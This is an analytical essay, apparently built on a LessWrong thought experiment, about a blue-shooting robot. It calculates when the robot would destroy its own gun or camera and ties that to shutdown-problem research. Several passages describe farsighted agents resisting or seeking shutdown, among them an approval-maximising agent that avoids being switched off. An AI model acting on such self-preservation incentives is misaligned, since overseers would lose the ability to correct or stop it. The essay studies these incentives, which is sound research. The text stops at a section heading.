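# Would a robot that values seeing blue and shooting destroy its own gun? Preferences over an agent's own observations and actions

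## What is the robot, and what happens in front of the mirror?

The blue-minimizing robot is a thought experiment about when a machine's behaviour justifies saying it has a goal. The writer Scott Alexander published it on 4 July 2011 in *The Blue-Minimizing Robot*, a post on LessWrong, a discussion site about human reasoning and artificial intelligence. The robot has a camera and fires a laser at whatever looks blue. Alexander used it to argue that a machine can behave just as if it had a goal without having one. The post opens a series on behaviour and motivation. LessWrong Wiki's *The Blue-Minimizing Robot (sequence)* lists the series' sixteen parts under "Yvain", Alexander's username at the time.

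In the comments, a few readers discussed a case that is not in the post, in which someone puts a blue-tinted mirror in front of the robot and the robot shoots itself. The exchange is only a few lines long and ends with one side conceding, but it also raises a general problem about preferences. Would a robot that really did prefer seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting destroy its own gun?

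### The program

Alexander's robot repeatedly moves forward a set distance and sweeps the scene with a camera mounted on a turret. During the sweep, it keeps computing the average colour of the pixels in the image as an RGB value, which is three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. If the blue number passes a threshold, the robot stops, fires its laser at the part of the world that corresponds to the blue area in the image, and continues on its way. Otherwise, it moves on without firing.

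That is the whole program. It doesn't check whether the shot hit anything or whether the blue object is still there afterwards. It also doesn't count blue objects or predict how many there will be. If a blue object survives the shot and turns up in the next sweep, the robot fires again for the same reason.

In the theory of agents, the robot's camera is a sensor, a part through which it perceives. Its laser, which commenters call a gun, is an actuator, a part through which it acts. An observation is the sensors' output at one moment, whether or not it is accurate. An action is what the agent does at one moment. Only two observations matter here, blue and no blue, and only two actions, shooting and not shooting. An agent's history is the whole sequence of its observations and actions.

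Shooting has two stages. The program sends a command to the gun, and then the gun fires. As long as the gun works, it fires whenever the program sends the command, so nobody needs separate words for the two stages. In front of the mirror, the program can send the command without the gun firing.

### The hologram and the lens

Anyone who watched this robot work would say that it destroys blue objects. Alexander suggests it might be a surgical robot that burns away cancer cells marked with blue dye, or a weapon that the US Department of Homeland Security built against terrorists in blue uniforms. An onlooker would naturally call it a blue-minimizer, a machine that exists to reduce the amount of blue in the world. Alexander then adds a mind of human intelligence in a side module. This mind can't read the robot's source code and learns about itself only by watching what the robot does, so it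 might well reach the same conclusion.

Then he puts the robot in a room with a grey projector that casts a hologram of a blue object five metres in front of itself. The robot does nothing when its camera passes over the projector, but it fires when the camera reaches the hologram, and the beam goes straight through. The robot enters the room several times and does the same each time. A machine that was trying to reduce the amount of blue would shoot the projector. Teaching the side module what a hologram is and how a projector makes one doesn't help, because the program that controls the laser still runs as before.

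In the next case, someone fits a lens over the camera that inverts the colours, so that yellow things register as blue. The robot keeps firing at whatever registers as blue, so it now shoots yellow objects. It doesn't shoot the person with the lens to prevent this, unless that person is wearing blue. It also doesn't correct for the lens afterwards by aiming at whatever registers as yellow, which would be the things that are really blue. The mind in the side module knows that it is shooting the wrong things and may be horrified, but it can't do anything about it.

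Alexander playfully imagines the explanations that the distressed robot might hear. Quirinus Quirrell, a character from the Harry Potter books, tells it that robots really care about status and only pretend to care about blue. The economist Robin Hanson tells it that it contains two agents, one against blue and one against yellow, which might agree to take turns. Anna Salamon, another LessWrong writer, tells it that robots are not automatically strategic and that it must learn techniques for keeping its goal in view. Each adviser assumes that the robot has a goal. Alexander grants that each has part of the answer, but he thinks the earlier mistake was calling the robot a blue-minimizer in the first place.

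Alexander concludes that the robot is "a behavior-executor, not a utility-maximizer". A utility function gives a number to each thing an agent might bring about, with higher numbers for what it prefers, and a utility-maximiser picks the action that leads to the highest number. One could still try to attribute a goal to the robot by writing a more careful utility function, such as one that penalises whatever its present visual system represents as blue, with an exception for holograms. Alexander compares this to overfitting a curve, which means bending a formula to pass through every existing data point, so that it predicts the next one badly. If Homeland Security built the robot to kill people in blue uniforms, that goal was Homeland Security's, and it was lost when the engineers turned it into code.

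The hologram and lens cases are strong evidence against the claim that the robot aims to reduce the amount of blue in the world. They are weaker evidence against the more modest claim that it has a preference about its own observations and actions. In both cases, what is in front of the robot changes, but its camera still detects blue and it still shoots. Someone who wanted to credit the robot with a preference could look for it in that pairing of observation and action instead of in the blue objects.

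### The exchange about the mirror

One reader of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* did roughly this, though only as a concession. The reader agreed with Alexander that the robot has no goal, because it has no total preference ordering over states of the world. Under a total ordering, the robot would either prefer one of any two states or be indifferent between them. Without one, the robot has no general utility function, since such a function gives every state a number, and any two numbers can be compared. The reader compared the robot to tax software, which fills in forms without any general aim of maximising the number of completed forms. At best, the reader wrote, one could say that the robot prefers "I see blue and I shoot" to "I see blue and I don't shoot".

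This is a conditional preference, a preference between two options given some condition. The condition is that the robot sees blue, and the options are shooting and not shooting.

A second reader thought that even this was too much. The reader objected that the robot would shoot itself if a blue-tinted mirror were placed in front of it, even though this would greatly reduce its ability to shoot in future. The tint makes the mirror register as blue, so the robot fires at it, and the beam reflects back at the turret, provided the robot faces the mirror squarely. The reader also argued more generally that one can't really give an arbitrary program a nontrivial utility function. "Nontrivial" excludes functions that just assign a high number to whatever the program happens to do and a low number to everything else.

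The objection depends on an assumption about time. It treats the preference for shooting as a reason to keep the gun in working order, and that follows only if the robot counts later shots as well as the present one. Theorists of choice over time express this with a discount factor, a number from 0 up to but not including 1, by which they multiply value for each step of delay. If u₀ is the utility of the present step, u₁ that of the next and so on, and γ is the discount factor, the agent tries to maximise

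u₀ + γu₁ + γ²u₂ + γ³u₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.5, something worth 1 now counts for 0.5 if it comes one step later and 0.25 if it comes two steps later. With γ = 0, the agent is myopic. Only the present step counts, so losing its gun a moment from now gives it no reason to hold fire. A farsighted agent, with γ above 0, weighs that loss against the value of shooting now. The second reader tacitly assumes that the robot is farsighted, but nobody in the exchange raised the point.

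A third reader replied that a destroyed robot can neither see blue nor shoot. The robot was supposed to prefer seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting, so if it shoots itself in the mirror, it never ends up in the state it ranks lower. The reader concluded that the modest preference had survived, but later added a line to the comment taking this back.

A change to the example prompted the retraction. The next commenter argued that if the robot knew its camera was indestructible and its gun was fragile, it would still shoot at the mirror and would destroy only the gun. The third reader's defence no longer works in this case. The camera still functions and the mirror, if it survives, still looks blue, but the gun is gone. The robot has put itself in the state of seeing blue and not shooting, which it supposedly ranks lower, and it may stay there for a long time.

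In Alexander's set-up, whatever the robot knows is in the side module, which has no influence on the laser. (Another reader asked whether the robot simply has two programs that don't interact, one for shooting blue and one for thinking.) The robot therefore fires at the mirror however much it knows about its gun, just as it fires at the hologram however much it knows about projectors. It would behave the same way whether or not losing the gun mattered to it, so the example doesn't show a robot that weighs the loss and accepts it. This is a problem for anyone who wants the preference to explain the behaviour.

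The next move was to change the preference. Perhaps the robot prefers "I see blue and I try to shoot", where trying means sending the command to fire, whether or not the gun fires. After the gun breaks, the camera still reports blue and the program still sends the command. The robot can therefore wreck its gun in front of the mirror and remain in the state it prefers at every later step.

The next commenter objected that the robot wouldn't mind if it shot itself and damaged its own program, so that it no longer even tried to shoot when it saw blue. The beam reflected by the mirror can hit the computer as easily as the gun. If it does, and the camera survives, the robot sees blue and sends no command, which is the lower-ranked state on the revised reading. The program has no instruction to avoid this outcome, just as it has none to protect the gun. One commenter then conceded that they were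 "inclined to agree" that goals do not describe the robot's behaviour.

A shot begins as a command in the program, passes through the gun and ends in a hit. After an objection, the defenders of the preference moved what the robot was supposed to value from the firing back to the command. Their opponent then imagined a mirror shot that broke the chain even earlier, by damaging the program. Perhaps the only position left to them was a preference for doing whatever the program does, which one could ascribe to any machine, so the concession is easy to understand. But the damaged program, like the broken gun, counts against the preference only given the hidden premise that the robot cares about later steps, and the readers never specified how much it cares.

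### What the preference leaves open

They also didn't settle how seeing blue compares with seeing no blue, which bears directly on the third reader's defence. The conditional preference only ranks two states in which the robot sees blue. Someone who would rather break a leg next to a hospital than halfway up a mountain hasn't expressed a wish to break a leg, and we can't tell from that preference alone whether they would try to avoid the accident or do something that makes it more likely.

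The table illustrates the gap with invented numbers. Each column is a possible utility function for one step of a robot's operation, and for now only the order of the numbers within a column matters.

| What happens at one step | Robot that seeks blue | Robot that avoids blue | Robot that likes blue only when it can shoot |
|---|---|---|---|
| It sees blue and shoots | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| It sees blue and doesn't shoot | 1 | 0 | −1 |
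| It sees no blue | 0 | 2 | 0 |

In every column the first number is higher than the second, so all three robots have the preference that the first reader described. Each would shoot a harmless blue object in front of it if nothing else were at stake. Otherwise they would behave very differently. The robot in the first column would look for blue rooms and stay in them even with a broken gun. The second would keep its camera pointed at grey walls and shoot only when blue came into view anyway. The third would look for blue as long as its gun worked and avoid blue once it didn't.

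Suppose that the mirror shot destroys the whole robot, and count a destroyed robot as one that sees no blue. (One could object that a destroyed camera reports nothing, which is different from reporting "no blue".) Destruction is then the best available future for the robot that avoids blue and the worst for the robot that seeks it. The third reader was right that a destroyed robot escapes the state of seeing blue and not shooting, but whether that escape is worth anything depends on the values in the bottom row, which the conditional preference doesn't specify.

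The indestructible camera was a harder case for the defenders because it rules out the bottom row. As long as the mirror stays in view, the robot sees blue whatever it does, so the only states left are the two that the preference does rank. Even then, the ranking doesn't settle whether to fire. A robot that holds fire to spare its gun is also seeing blue and not shooting, and is doing so now. Whether that sacrifice is worthwhile depends on how much blue it can expect to shoot at safely later and on its discount factor.

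Alexander's robot doesn't help us choose between the columns. Steering towards blue, or away from it, would be some evidence of a preference, but this robot moves forward by the same distance whatever its camera reports. Its program has no instruction that would let it steer by colour, so it would move the same way under any of the three utility functions. Its movement is therefore not evidence that it is indifferent between seeing blue and seeing none.

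## When does it pay the robot to destroy its gun?

The readers who argued about the mirror in 2011 never specified how the robot ranks seeing no blue, how often it will come across blue again or how heavily it discounts later steps. Given numbers for all three, we can calculate whether it should fire. The model below is an original calculation and is about as small as a model of this case can be.

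### Three numbers and a mirror

Time runs in steps, and at each step the robot receives one of three utilities:

- a, if it sees blue and its gun fires
- b, if it sees blue and its gun doesn't fire
- c, if it sees no blue

The robot in the thread prefers seeing blue and shooting to seeing blue and not shooting. This means only that a is greater than b, and it puts no limit on c.

The blue-tinted mirror is in front of the robot at the present step and never appears again. At each later step, something blue that is safe to shoot comes into view with probability p, regardless of what the robot has done before. The discount factor is γ, as in the earlier sum. We assume the robot foresees exactly what the reflected beam will break, which is a strong assumption because the robot would have to recognise itself in the mirror. A shot that wrecks the gun still counts as a shot, so the robot gets the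 value a for it. The calculation would be different for a robot that valued only the attempt to fire.

These utilities depend only on the camera's output and what the gun does, so the robot values a hologram as much as a cancer cell. The post *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* classifies agents by whether they assign utility to states of the environment, their own internal states, their observations, their actions, or some mixture of these. This robot assigns utility to a mixture of observations and actions.

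The same post describes conditional utility functions, which take in something such as an observation and return the utility function that the agent acts on. The preference from the thread fits this description well, since it ranks shooting above not shooting given that the robot sees blue. The post tentatively suggests that a conditional agent should treat whatever it conditions on as certain. A robot built that way would treat the blue it sees as a fixed fact and have no preference about seeing more or less of it. But a farsighted robot needs such a preference to decide whether to risk its camera, so the model has to include c.

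Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, gives an everyday example of a conditional preference: a dog drops something disgusting when its owner asks, but would otherwise rather eat it. We can't tell from its obedience whether the dog likes being asked. For the robot, c supplies this kind of missing information.

### If only the gun breaks

Suppose that the beam wrecks the gun and leaves the camera working. If the robot fires, it gets a now. From then on, it gets b whenever blue appears and c whenever it doesn't. If the robot holds fire, it gets b now, and afterwards a whenever blue appears and c whenever it doesn't. The discounts on all the later steps add up to γ + γ² + γ³ + …, which equals γ/(1−γ). The total values are therefore

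Fire: a + (γ/(1−γ)) × (pb + (1−p)c)

Hold fire: b + (γ/(1−γ)) × (pa + (1−p)c)

Both totals contain the same amount of c, because breaking the gun doesn't change how much blue the robot sees. The value of firing minus the value of holding fire is

(a − b) × (1 − γp/(1−γ))

Since a is greater than b, the sign depends only on the second bracket. The robot does better by destroying its gun only if γp/(1−γ) is less than 1, or equivalently, if p is less than (1−γ)/γ. If the two are equal, the robot is indifferent.

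The three utilities no longer appear in the condition. The remaining term, γp/(1−γ), is the number of blue things the robot can expect to see after the present step, with each one discounted for delay. If we call this number N, then firing at the mirror gains the robot one shot now and loses it N shots later. Every shot is worth the same amount to the robot, a − b, so it only has to compare N with 1. Making a − b a hundred times larger would make both the gain and the loss a hundred times larger.

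With γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5, N is 0.45/0.1, or 4.5, so the robot would be giving up 4.5 shots for one. Every robot with the stated preference should therefore hold fire, however much it likes or dislikes seeing blue.

If the robot thinks the beam will break the gun with probability d, it expects to lose dN shots instead of N. At N = 4.5, it should take the shot if d is below about 22%.

### If the camera breaks

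Now suppose that the beam destroys the camera. It doesn't matter whether the gun survives, because a robot that never sees blue again can never receive a or b again. Counting a blind robot as one that sees no blue, it gets c at every later step:

Fire: a + (γ/(1−γ)) × c

The value of holding fire is the same as before. The difference between them is now

(a − b) − (γp/(1−γ)) × (a − c)

The robot gains a − b from the present shot. It loses a − c each time blue would have appeared later, because it would have been shooting and instead sees nothing blue. This time the choice depends heavily on c. If a is greater than c, the robot should fire only if N is less than (a−b)/(a−c). If c is at least as high as a, the robot loses nothing by going blind and should fire however patient it is.

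Adding the same amount to a, b and c changes neither result, since both formulas contain only differences. A negative utility therefore has no special meaning by itself. What matters is where c lies in relation to the other two. (This depends on the assumption that a blind or destroyed robot goes on receiving c at each step. If its history simply stopped, adding a constant would make survival more or less attractive.)

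### Three robots with the same preference

The table compares three robots. The bonus robot gains 1 each time it sees blue and shoots. The penalty robot loses 1 each time it sees blue and doesn't shoot. The blue-hating robot loses 1 each time it sees blue and shoots, and 2 each time it sees blue and doesn't. In all three cases a − b is 1, so the robots hold the preference from the thread equally strongly. The last two columns give the value of firing at the mirror minus the value of holding fire, with γ = 0.9 and p = 0.5.

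| Robot | a (sees blue, fires) | b (sees blue, doesn't fire) | c (sees no blue) | Only the gun breaks | The camera breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bonus robot | 1 | 0 | 0 | −3.5: holds fire | −3.5: holds fire |
| Penalty robot | 0 | −1 | 0 | −3.5: holds fire | +1: fires |
| Blue-hating robot | −1 | −2 | 0 | −3.5: holds fire | +5.5: fires |

The bonus robot gets the same result in both columns. Once it has lost its gun, it is indifferent between seeing blue and seeing no blue, so it has no further use for its camera.

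The gun is useful to the penalty robot only because shooting prevents penalties. If the robot loses the gun but keeps the camera, it gets a penalty every time it later sees blue. It gets no later penalties if it loses the camera, because it can no longer see blue. Firing at the mirror prevents the present penalty and adds no later ones, which accounts for the +1.

The blue-hating robot gains 1 now by firing, and it also benefits from going blind because it avoids losing 1 at each of the 4.5 sightings it expected.

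The robots that illustrated the missing bottom row earlier fit the same formulas. The robot that avoids blue, with utilities 1, 0 and 2, is the blue-hating robot with 2 added to every number, so it makes the same choices. The one that seeks blue, with utilities 2, 1 and 0, gets −8 if the camera breaks and guards its camera more carefully than its gun. The one that likes blue only when it can shoot, with utilities 1, −1 and 0, gets −7 if it loses only the gun and −2.5 if it loses the camera as well, so it would rather be destroyed completely than see blue things it can't shoot.

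Someone who had only seen these robots meet harmless blue objects couldn't tell them apart, because they all shoot every time. Testing them with a mirror that endangers only the gun wouldn't help, since they would all hold fire. The bonus robot and the penalty robot would act differently if the mirror endangered the camera.

### The penalty robot in the thread

In effect, the readers of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* were arguing about different robots. The reader who introduced the mirror complained that the robot would greatly reduce its ability to shoot in future. This is a good reason for the bonus robot not to shoot, since it would lose the bonus from each later shot.

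The reply was that a destroyed robot can't see blue either, so it never ends up in the state it ranks lower. This doesn't answer the objection for the bonus robot, which would still have lost its bonuses, but it fully answers it for the penalty robot, which has only one state to avoid and can never be in it again once destroyed. The +1 in the table expresses this reply numerically.

The example then changed to a robot with an indestructible camera and a fragile gun. The penalty robot's figure drops from +1 to −3.5, so it should hold fire, but everyone in the thread agreed that the robot in the story would shoot. The reader who had defended the preference was therefore right to retract the defence, at least for a robot that expects more than one further sighting after discounting. The bonus robot's figure is −3.5 in both examples.

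The two comments also fit the blue-hating robot, because it too would switch from firing to holding fire. But nobody in this exchange suggested that seeing blue and shooting it was itself unwelcome. The reply requires only that seeing blue and not shooting be worse than the alternatives, and the penalty robot is the simplest robot for which that is true.

### How patience changes the choice

With γ = 0, N is also 0, and both formulas reduce to a − b. A myopic robot fires at the mirror regardless of which part the beam will break and how much it values seeing blue. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes an even simpler agent of this type, twitch-bot, which has no sensors and values only twitching in the present step, so it would twitch even if doing so were certain to tear it apart.

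If γ is below 0.5, the robot is too impatient to keep its gun and fires however often it expects to see blue. At γ = 0.5, the threshold (1−γ)/γ equals 1, so the robot is indifferent between firing and holding fire even if it would see blue at every later step. At γ = 0.8, it holds fire if it expects blue at more than one step in four. The threshold falls to one step in nine at γ = 0.9 and one in 99 at γ = 0.99. If blue appears at half of all steps, the robot switches from firing to holding fire when γ passes two thirds.

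Those figures apply to every robot when only the gun is at stake. When the camera is at stake, the effect of patience depends on the robot. Patience still makes the bonus robot more protective, but it has no effect on the penalty robot, whose figure is +1 at any discount factor. It makes the blue-hating robot more eager to fire, because a patient robot gives more weight to the blue it would otherwise have to see.

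Thornley (2024), in *The shutdown problem*, proves a similar result for an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent anyone from pressing it, or try to get someone to press it. Given certain conditions on its preferences, such as transitivity, an agent that prefers the button pressed or prefers it unpressed will try to bring about the outcome it prefers. Thornley also proves that the more patient the agent is, the more utility it will give up at an earlier step to prevent or cause its shutdown at a later one.

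Thornley describes an agent whose goal is to discover facts. Suppose it is patient enough that it would rather find no facts at the first step and 101 at the second than 50 at the first and none at the second. Then it will also give up 50 facts at the first step to avoid being shut down at the second, because it must avoid shutdown to find the 101.

The bonus robot makes the same trade when it holds fire in front of a mirror that could destroy it, giving up a shot worth 1 to keep later shots worth 4.5. Suppose instead that the blue-hating robot had a harmless blue object in front of it and could avoid ever seeing blue again by holding fire and switching itself off. At γ = 0.9 it would do so, giving up 1 to avoid an expected loss of 4.5. At γ = 0.5 the expected loss is only 0.5, so it would shoot and carry on.

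Thornley's first result assumes that the agent cares about its three possible actions only for what follows from them, but the robot at the mirror also values the act of firing. This is why the penalty robot has a definite answer in the table. It expects no penalties whether it is destroyed or survives with its gun, so it is indifferent between those futures. With an ordinary off switch, it would have no reason to prevent or cause the pressing. In front of the mirror, it has a reason to fire because it values the present shot.

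*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* warns that farsighted agents that value their own actions will resist being switched off. Its example is an agent that picks the sequence of actions with the highest total approval from a human overseer, and so avoids shutdown to collect more approval later. This agent is like the bonus robot, with approval in place of blue. The warning seems too general, because farsightedness gives an agent a reason to survive only if it expects the steps ahead to be worth more to it than shutdown. The penalty robot is just as farsighted and also values its own actions, but it has nothing to collect later. The same is true of an approval-maximising agent whose overseer only ever deducts points.

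Thornley finds training impatient agents a promising possible solution to the shutdown problem, but points out that less patient agents are generally less useful. A myopic version of the robot, for example, won't resist anyone who wants to disable it, but it also won't keep itself in working order, and the first blue-tinted mirror it meets could put it permanently out of action.

### Rare blue and permanent mirrors

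Even a patient robot will destroy its gun if blue appears so rarely that it would hardly ever use the gun. If γ stays at 0.9 but blue appears at only one step in ten, N is 0.9, just under 1. Firing at a mirror that breaks only the gun is then worth +0.1 to all three robots, so they all destroy their guns. If blue appears at one step in fifty, N is 0.18 and the value of firing rises to +0.82.

If the beam destroys the camera too, the figures at one step in ten are +0.1 for the bonus robot, +1 for the penalty robot and +1.9 for the blue-hating robot, so all three fire. In a grey room, every robot with the stated preference would shoot itself, so a test that uses a mirror to learn how a robot values blue would have to take place somewhere with plenty of blue.

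The model also assumes that the mirror goes away after one step, which the commenters never specified. This assumption affects whether the robot should fire. When only the gun is at risk, N includes only blue that the robot can shoot without damage. If mirrors keep turning up among the harmless objects, a robot that holds fire now will hold fire at those mirrors too, so it gains nothing from them by keeping its gun. In the extreme case, the mirror stays in front of the robot forever and nothing else blue ever appears. Then N is 0, and even the most patient robot should fire at once, because it could never use the gun without breaking it.

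A permanent mirror that reflects the beam into the camera raises a different question. If the robot never fires, it sees blue and doesn't shoot at every step, and gets b each time. If it fires, it gets a once and c ever after. The difference is

(a − b) − (γ/(1−γ)) × (b − c)

The bonus robot gets +1 from this, so it shoots. The robot that seeks blue, with utilities 2, 1 and 0, would get 1 − 9 = −8. It never shoots, even though it will never have anything else to shoot at, because it would rather keep looking at the mirror than take one shot and never see anything blue again.

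### Covering the camera and firing past the mirror

Suppose that the robot's camera is indestructible, but that the robot now has a third option: from the next step onwards, it can cover the lens without penalty. If the penalty robot fires at the mirror and breaks its gun, it can then cover the lens, see no blue and get 0 at every later step instead of the penalties. This raises the value of firing from −3.5 to +1, so the robot now destroys its gun.

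The blue-hating robot also changes its choice. It would cover its camera whether or not it still had a gun, so its future is the same either way, and taking the shot gains it 1. The bonus robot doesn't benefit from the cover, because seeing blue without a gun is already worth the same to it as seeing no blue. Its figure stays at −3.5.

This qualifies the earlier result that a, b and c don't matter when only the gun breaks. They didn't matter because the robot couldn't control how much blue it saw. If it can control that, its attitude to blue affects the choice again. The commenter who made the camera indestructible seems to have assumed that the robot would also have to keep it open.

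The robot could also fire past the mirror, at the ceiling for example. It still sees blue and its gun still fires, so it gets a, and nothing breaks. This beats holding fire by a − b, which is positive for every robot with the stated preference. If only the gun is at risk, it also beats shooting the mirror, by N × (a − b). So a farsighted robot that could aim elsewhere would never destroy its gun in front of the mirror if it expected to see any more blue, however rarely.

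If the camera is at risk, firing past the mirror beats shooting the mirror by N × (a − c). For the bonus robot, the difference is +4.5, so it fires at the ceiling. For the penalty robot, the difference is 0. It was willing to destroy itself only because it had nothing but the mirror to shoot at, and with a harmless target available, it is indifferent between the two. For the blue-hating robot, the difference is −4.5, so it shoots the mirror even though it could have fired without losing its camera. One commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* expected something similar, and thought that a variant of the robot that plans ahead and wants to avoid seeing blue would find a mirror so that it could burn out its own camera.

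Alexander's program only lets the robot aim its laser at the part of the scene that looks blue. But the preference that the readers tried to ascribe to the robot doesn't mention a target. A robot with only that preference would consider shooting a hole in the ceiling just as good as shooting one in the blue object.

### Would most robots protect themselves?

Another approach is to ask what robots with randomly chosen utilities would usually do. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) addresses a general version of this question for environments in which an agent can be shut down or destroyed. It proves that in many of these environments, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options open. (A reward function plays the same role here as a utility function.) The proof relies on a symmetry. If the futures open to a surviving agent include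 a copy of those open to a destroyed one, plus some others, then swapping rewards between states can turn any reward function that favours destruction into one that favours survival. The reverse isn't always possible, so more reward functions favour survival.

If a is greater than b, c can rank below both, between them or above both. These three orders are equally likely if we draw a, b and c independently from the same continuous distribution. A sufficiently patient robot protects its camera in the first two and gives it up in the third. So two thirds of very patient robots would refuse to fire at a mirror that could blind them, which agrees with the general tendency.

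Thorstad discusses a related theorem by the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They start from a reward function that makes shutdown optimal and swap the reward for being shut down with the reward for a state the agent can keep returning to. If the discount factor is high enough, shutdown is no longer optimal. Something similar happens to the blue-hating robot if we swap a and c, so that its utilities become 0, −2 and −1. Firing at a mirror and so breaking the camera now has a value of 2 − N. If blue appears at half of all steps, the robot doesn't fire when γ is above 0.8.

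Using this theorem to predict what a real agent will do requires knowing how likely each reward function is. As Thorstad explains, Krakovna and Kramar assume that training is equally likely to produce any reward function under which the agent performs optimally in the situations it met during training. Thorstad finds this implausible and compares it to predicting what a person will do on coming across an unattended albino snake. People who have learned not to steal goats and garden snakes apply what they learned when they see an albino one. If training instead left every reward function for new situations equally likely, the chance that the person would walk away could be no more than one half, and it would fall with each additional thing the person could do with the snake.

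I think the same objection applies to the two thirds.

It is the result of a random draw, but people don't choose a robot's utilities at random. An engineer who gives a surgical robot one point for every blue cell it burns is trying to build the bonus robot, and one who deducts a point for every blue cell it passes over is trying to build the penalty robot. Turner and colleagues make a related point about their measure of power, which averages how well an agent can do from a given state across a range of reward functions. If the range contains only one function, which rewards only being shut down, then the shutdown state gives the agent the most power. For a particular robot, we need to know a, b and c, because the two engineers could watch their robots burn the same cells for years without finding out that only one of them had any reason to protect its camera.

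## Does the robot value the hit, the shot or the attempt?

The robots in the last calculation get their points when the gun fires. The readers of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* also started by assuming that the robot values firing, but one of them switched to the attempt to fire. The name "blue-minimizer" suggests a third robot that only wants to hit blue things. Each of these robots would have a different use for its gun.

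*Agents Over Cartesian World Models* quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano on a similar range of preferences about a chess move. A player might prefer the move itself because castling looks best, or might want to avoid losing a bishop, to win the game, or to get what winning would bring, such as respect for a research team. Similarly, the robot could value the command to fire, the firing, the hit, or whatever Homeland Security hoped the hit would achieve.

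### Where the robot stops and the world starts

The post models a Cartesian agent, one that stands outside its world and connects to it only through fixed channels for input and output. It sorts everything in the model into four types: states of the environment (E), observations (O), the agent's internal states (I) and actions (A). Four maps connect them:

- *observe* gives the observation that a state of the environment produces
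- *orient* turns an observation into a new internal state
- *decide* picks an action for each internal state
- *execute* gives the effect of an action on the environment

At the start of step t, the environment is in state e and the agent is in internal state i. The agent decides on an action a, and the environment moves to a new state e′ according to execute(e, a). The agent then receives an observation o from observe(e′, a) and enters a new internal state according to orient(o, i). The context cₜ = (e, i, a, o) records the step.

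A utility function can depend on any combination of the four types. If T is the combination and cₜ|T is the part of the context that belongs to it, the agent maximises the expected value of

U_T(c₀|T, 0) + U_T(c₁|T, 1) + U_T(c₂|T, 2) + …

The second argument of U_T is the time, so the function can give later steps less weight, as a discount factor does.

A machine that wants as many paperclips as possible has a utility function of type {E}. The post's virtual reality bot, which wants to build itself a perfect virtual environment, is of type {O}, and its meditation bot, which cares only about inner peace, is of type {I}. Twitch-bot is of type {A}. Its utility is 1 for twitching at time 0 and 0 for anything else.

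Strictly, the preference "I see blue and I shoot" is of type {I, A} rather than a mixture of O and A, because in the post's order of events the observation in each context arrives after the action. The blue the robot responds to reached its camera one step earlier and now exists for the robot only as an internal state. The post puts question-answering agents in the same class, since they value different answers to different questions.

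The word "shoot" is harder to place, because an action is whatever crosses from the agent to the environment, and someone has to decide where that boundary lies. If the gun is part of the robot, the action is the firing. If the robot consists only of its camera and program, the action is the command, and the gun is part of the environment, just like the mirror. A wrecked gun is then a fact about e that changes what the command to fire leads to. Replacing "I shoot" with "I try to shoot", as a reader of *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* did, moves the boundary from the muzzle back to the program.

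### Four robots at the mirror

Suppose again that the beam breaks only the gun, and that the mirror then goes away. With the same numbers as before, the robot can expect N = 4.5 more sightings after discounting. Each robot in the table gets one point for the thing it values and nothing otherwise. The agent's boundary is at the program, so the gun counts as part of the environment.

| Robot | What earns a point | Type | Value of firing minus value of holding fire |
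|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-destroyer | Its shot destroys a blue object | {E} | −4.5: holds fire |
| Blue-seer | Its camera reports blue | {O} | 0: indifferent |
| Shooter | It sees blue and the gun fires | {E, I} | −3.5: holds fire |
| Trier | It sees blue and sends the command to fire | {I, A} | +1: fires |

The shooter is the bonus robot from the last section under another name.

The blue-destroyer is the most careful with its gun. The beam bounces off the mirror and destroys nothing blue, so firing gains the robot nothing and loses it 4.5 later hits. Even a very impatient blue-destroyer holds fire, as long as it gives later steps some weight and expects to see blue again. If the shot also shattered the mirror, and the mirror counted as a blue object, firing would gain one hit and the robot would face the same choice as the shooter. The robot values the gun only as a tool, though. If a bucket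 of grey paint could get rid of more blue objects, a robot that wanted as few of them as possible would trade its gun for the bucket. A robot that scored only for blue objects it destroyed itself might prefer a bucket of blue paint, so that it could make more targets.

The blue-seer resembles the virtual reality bot. It doesn't care about the gun unless the gun affects what it sees, and in this example it doesn't. In other cases it might have a reason not to shoot, because shooting a blue object could remove something it likes looking at.

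### Trying with a broken gun

The trier's choice follows from the same kind of sum as before. The only change is that a and b now depend on whether the program sends the command, not on whether the gun fires. After a shot that breaks the gun, the camera still reports blue at a fraction p of later steps, and the program can still send the command each time:

Fire: a + (γ/(1−γ)) × (pa + (1−p)c)

Hold fire: b + (γ/(1−γ)) × (pa + (1−p)c)

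The later terms are identical, so firing is better by a − b. Neither the discount factor nor the frequency of blue affects the result. Unlike the shooter, the trier fires even if it is extremely patient and expects to see blue at every later step.

The trier still needs its camera, because if the beam blinds it, it loses its later attempts just as the shooter loses its later shots. The earlier formula for a broken camera therefore applies unchanged. A trier that gets a point for each attempt would fire at a mirror that sends the beam back into its gun, but not at one that endangers its camera.

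In the ordinary sense, a person who pulls the trigger of a gun they know is broken isn't trying to shoot anything. If an attempt requires some belief that it could succeed, a robot that knows its gun is wrecked can't attempt to shoot, and it loses the same 4.5 points as the shooter. The gun is expendable only if sending the command counts as trying regardless of what the robot believes, which seems to be how the commenters used the word.

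The trier can be willing to lose its gun without wanting to be rid of it. If it can fire harmlessly at the ceiling, it gets *a* whichever way it aims, so it is indifferent between keeping the gun and breaking it. This assumes, as the earlier model did, that the robot's shots don't affect how much blue it sees later. In practice a working laser destroys blue objects, which leaves the robot fewer occasions to try.

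Suppose a trier stays in a grey room with a single blue object and can aim only at what looks blue. If its gun works, its first shot destroys the object. If its gun is broken, the object stays in view forever. Each attempt has a utility of 1 and everything else has a utility of 0, with γ = 0.9. The trier with the working gun gets a total of 1. The trier with the broken gun gets 1 at every step, for a total of 1/(1−γ), or 10. A trier with a working gun would therefore have a good reason to break it on the way into the room.

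The result is reversed for a trier with the blue-hating robot's utilities of −1, −2 and 0. If its gun works, it gets −1 once and then its view is clear. If its gun is broken, it keeps making attempts it dislikes forever, for a total of −10, so it would repair the gun if it could. With the penalty robot's utilities of 0, −1 and 0, the total is 0 whether or not the gun works. All three robots prefer "I see blue and I try to shoot" to "I see blue and I don't try", and all three fire at a mirror that threatens only the gun.

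### Following a rule

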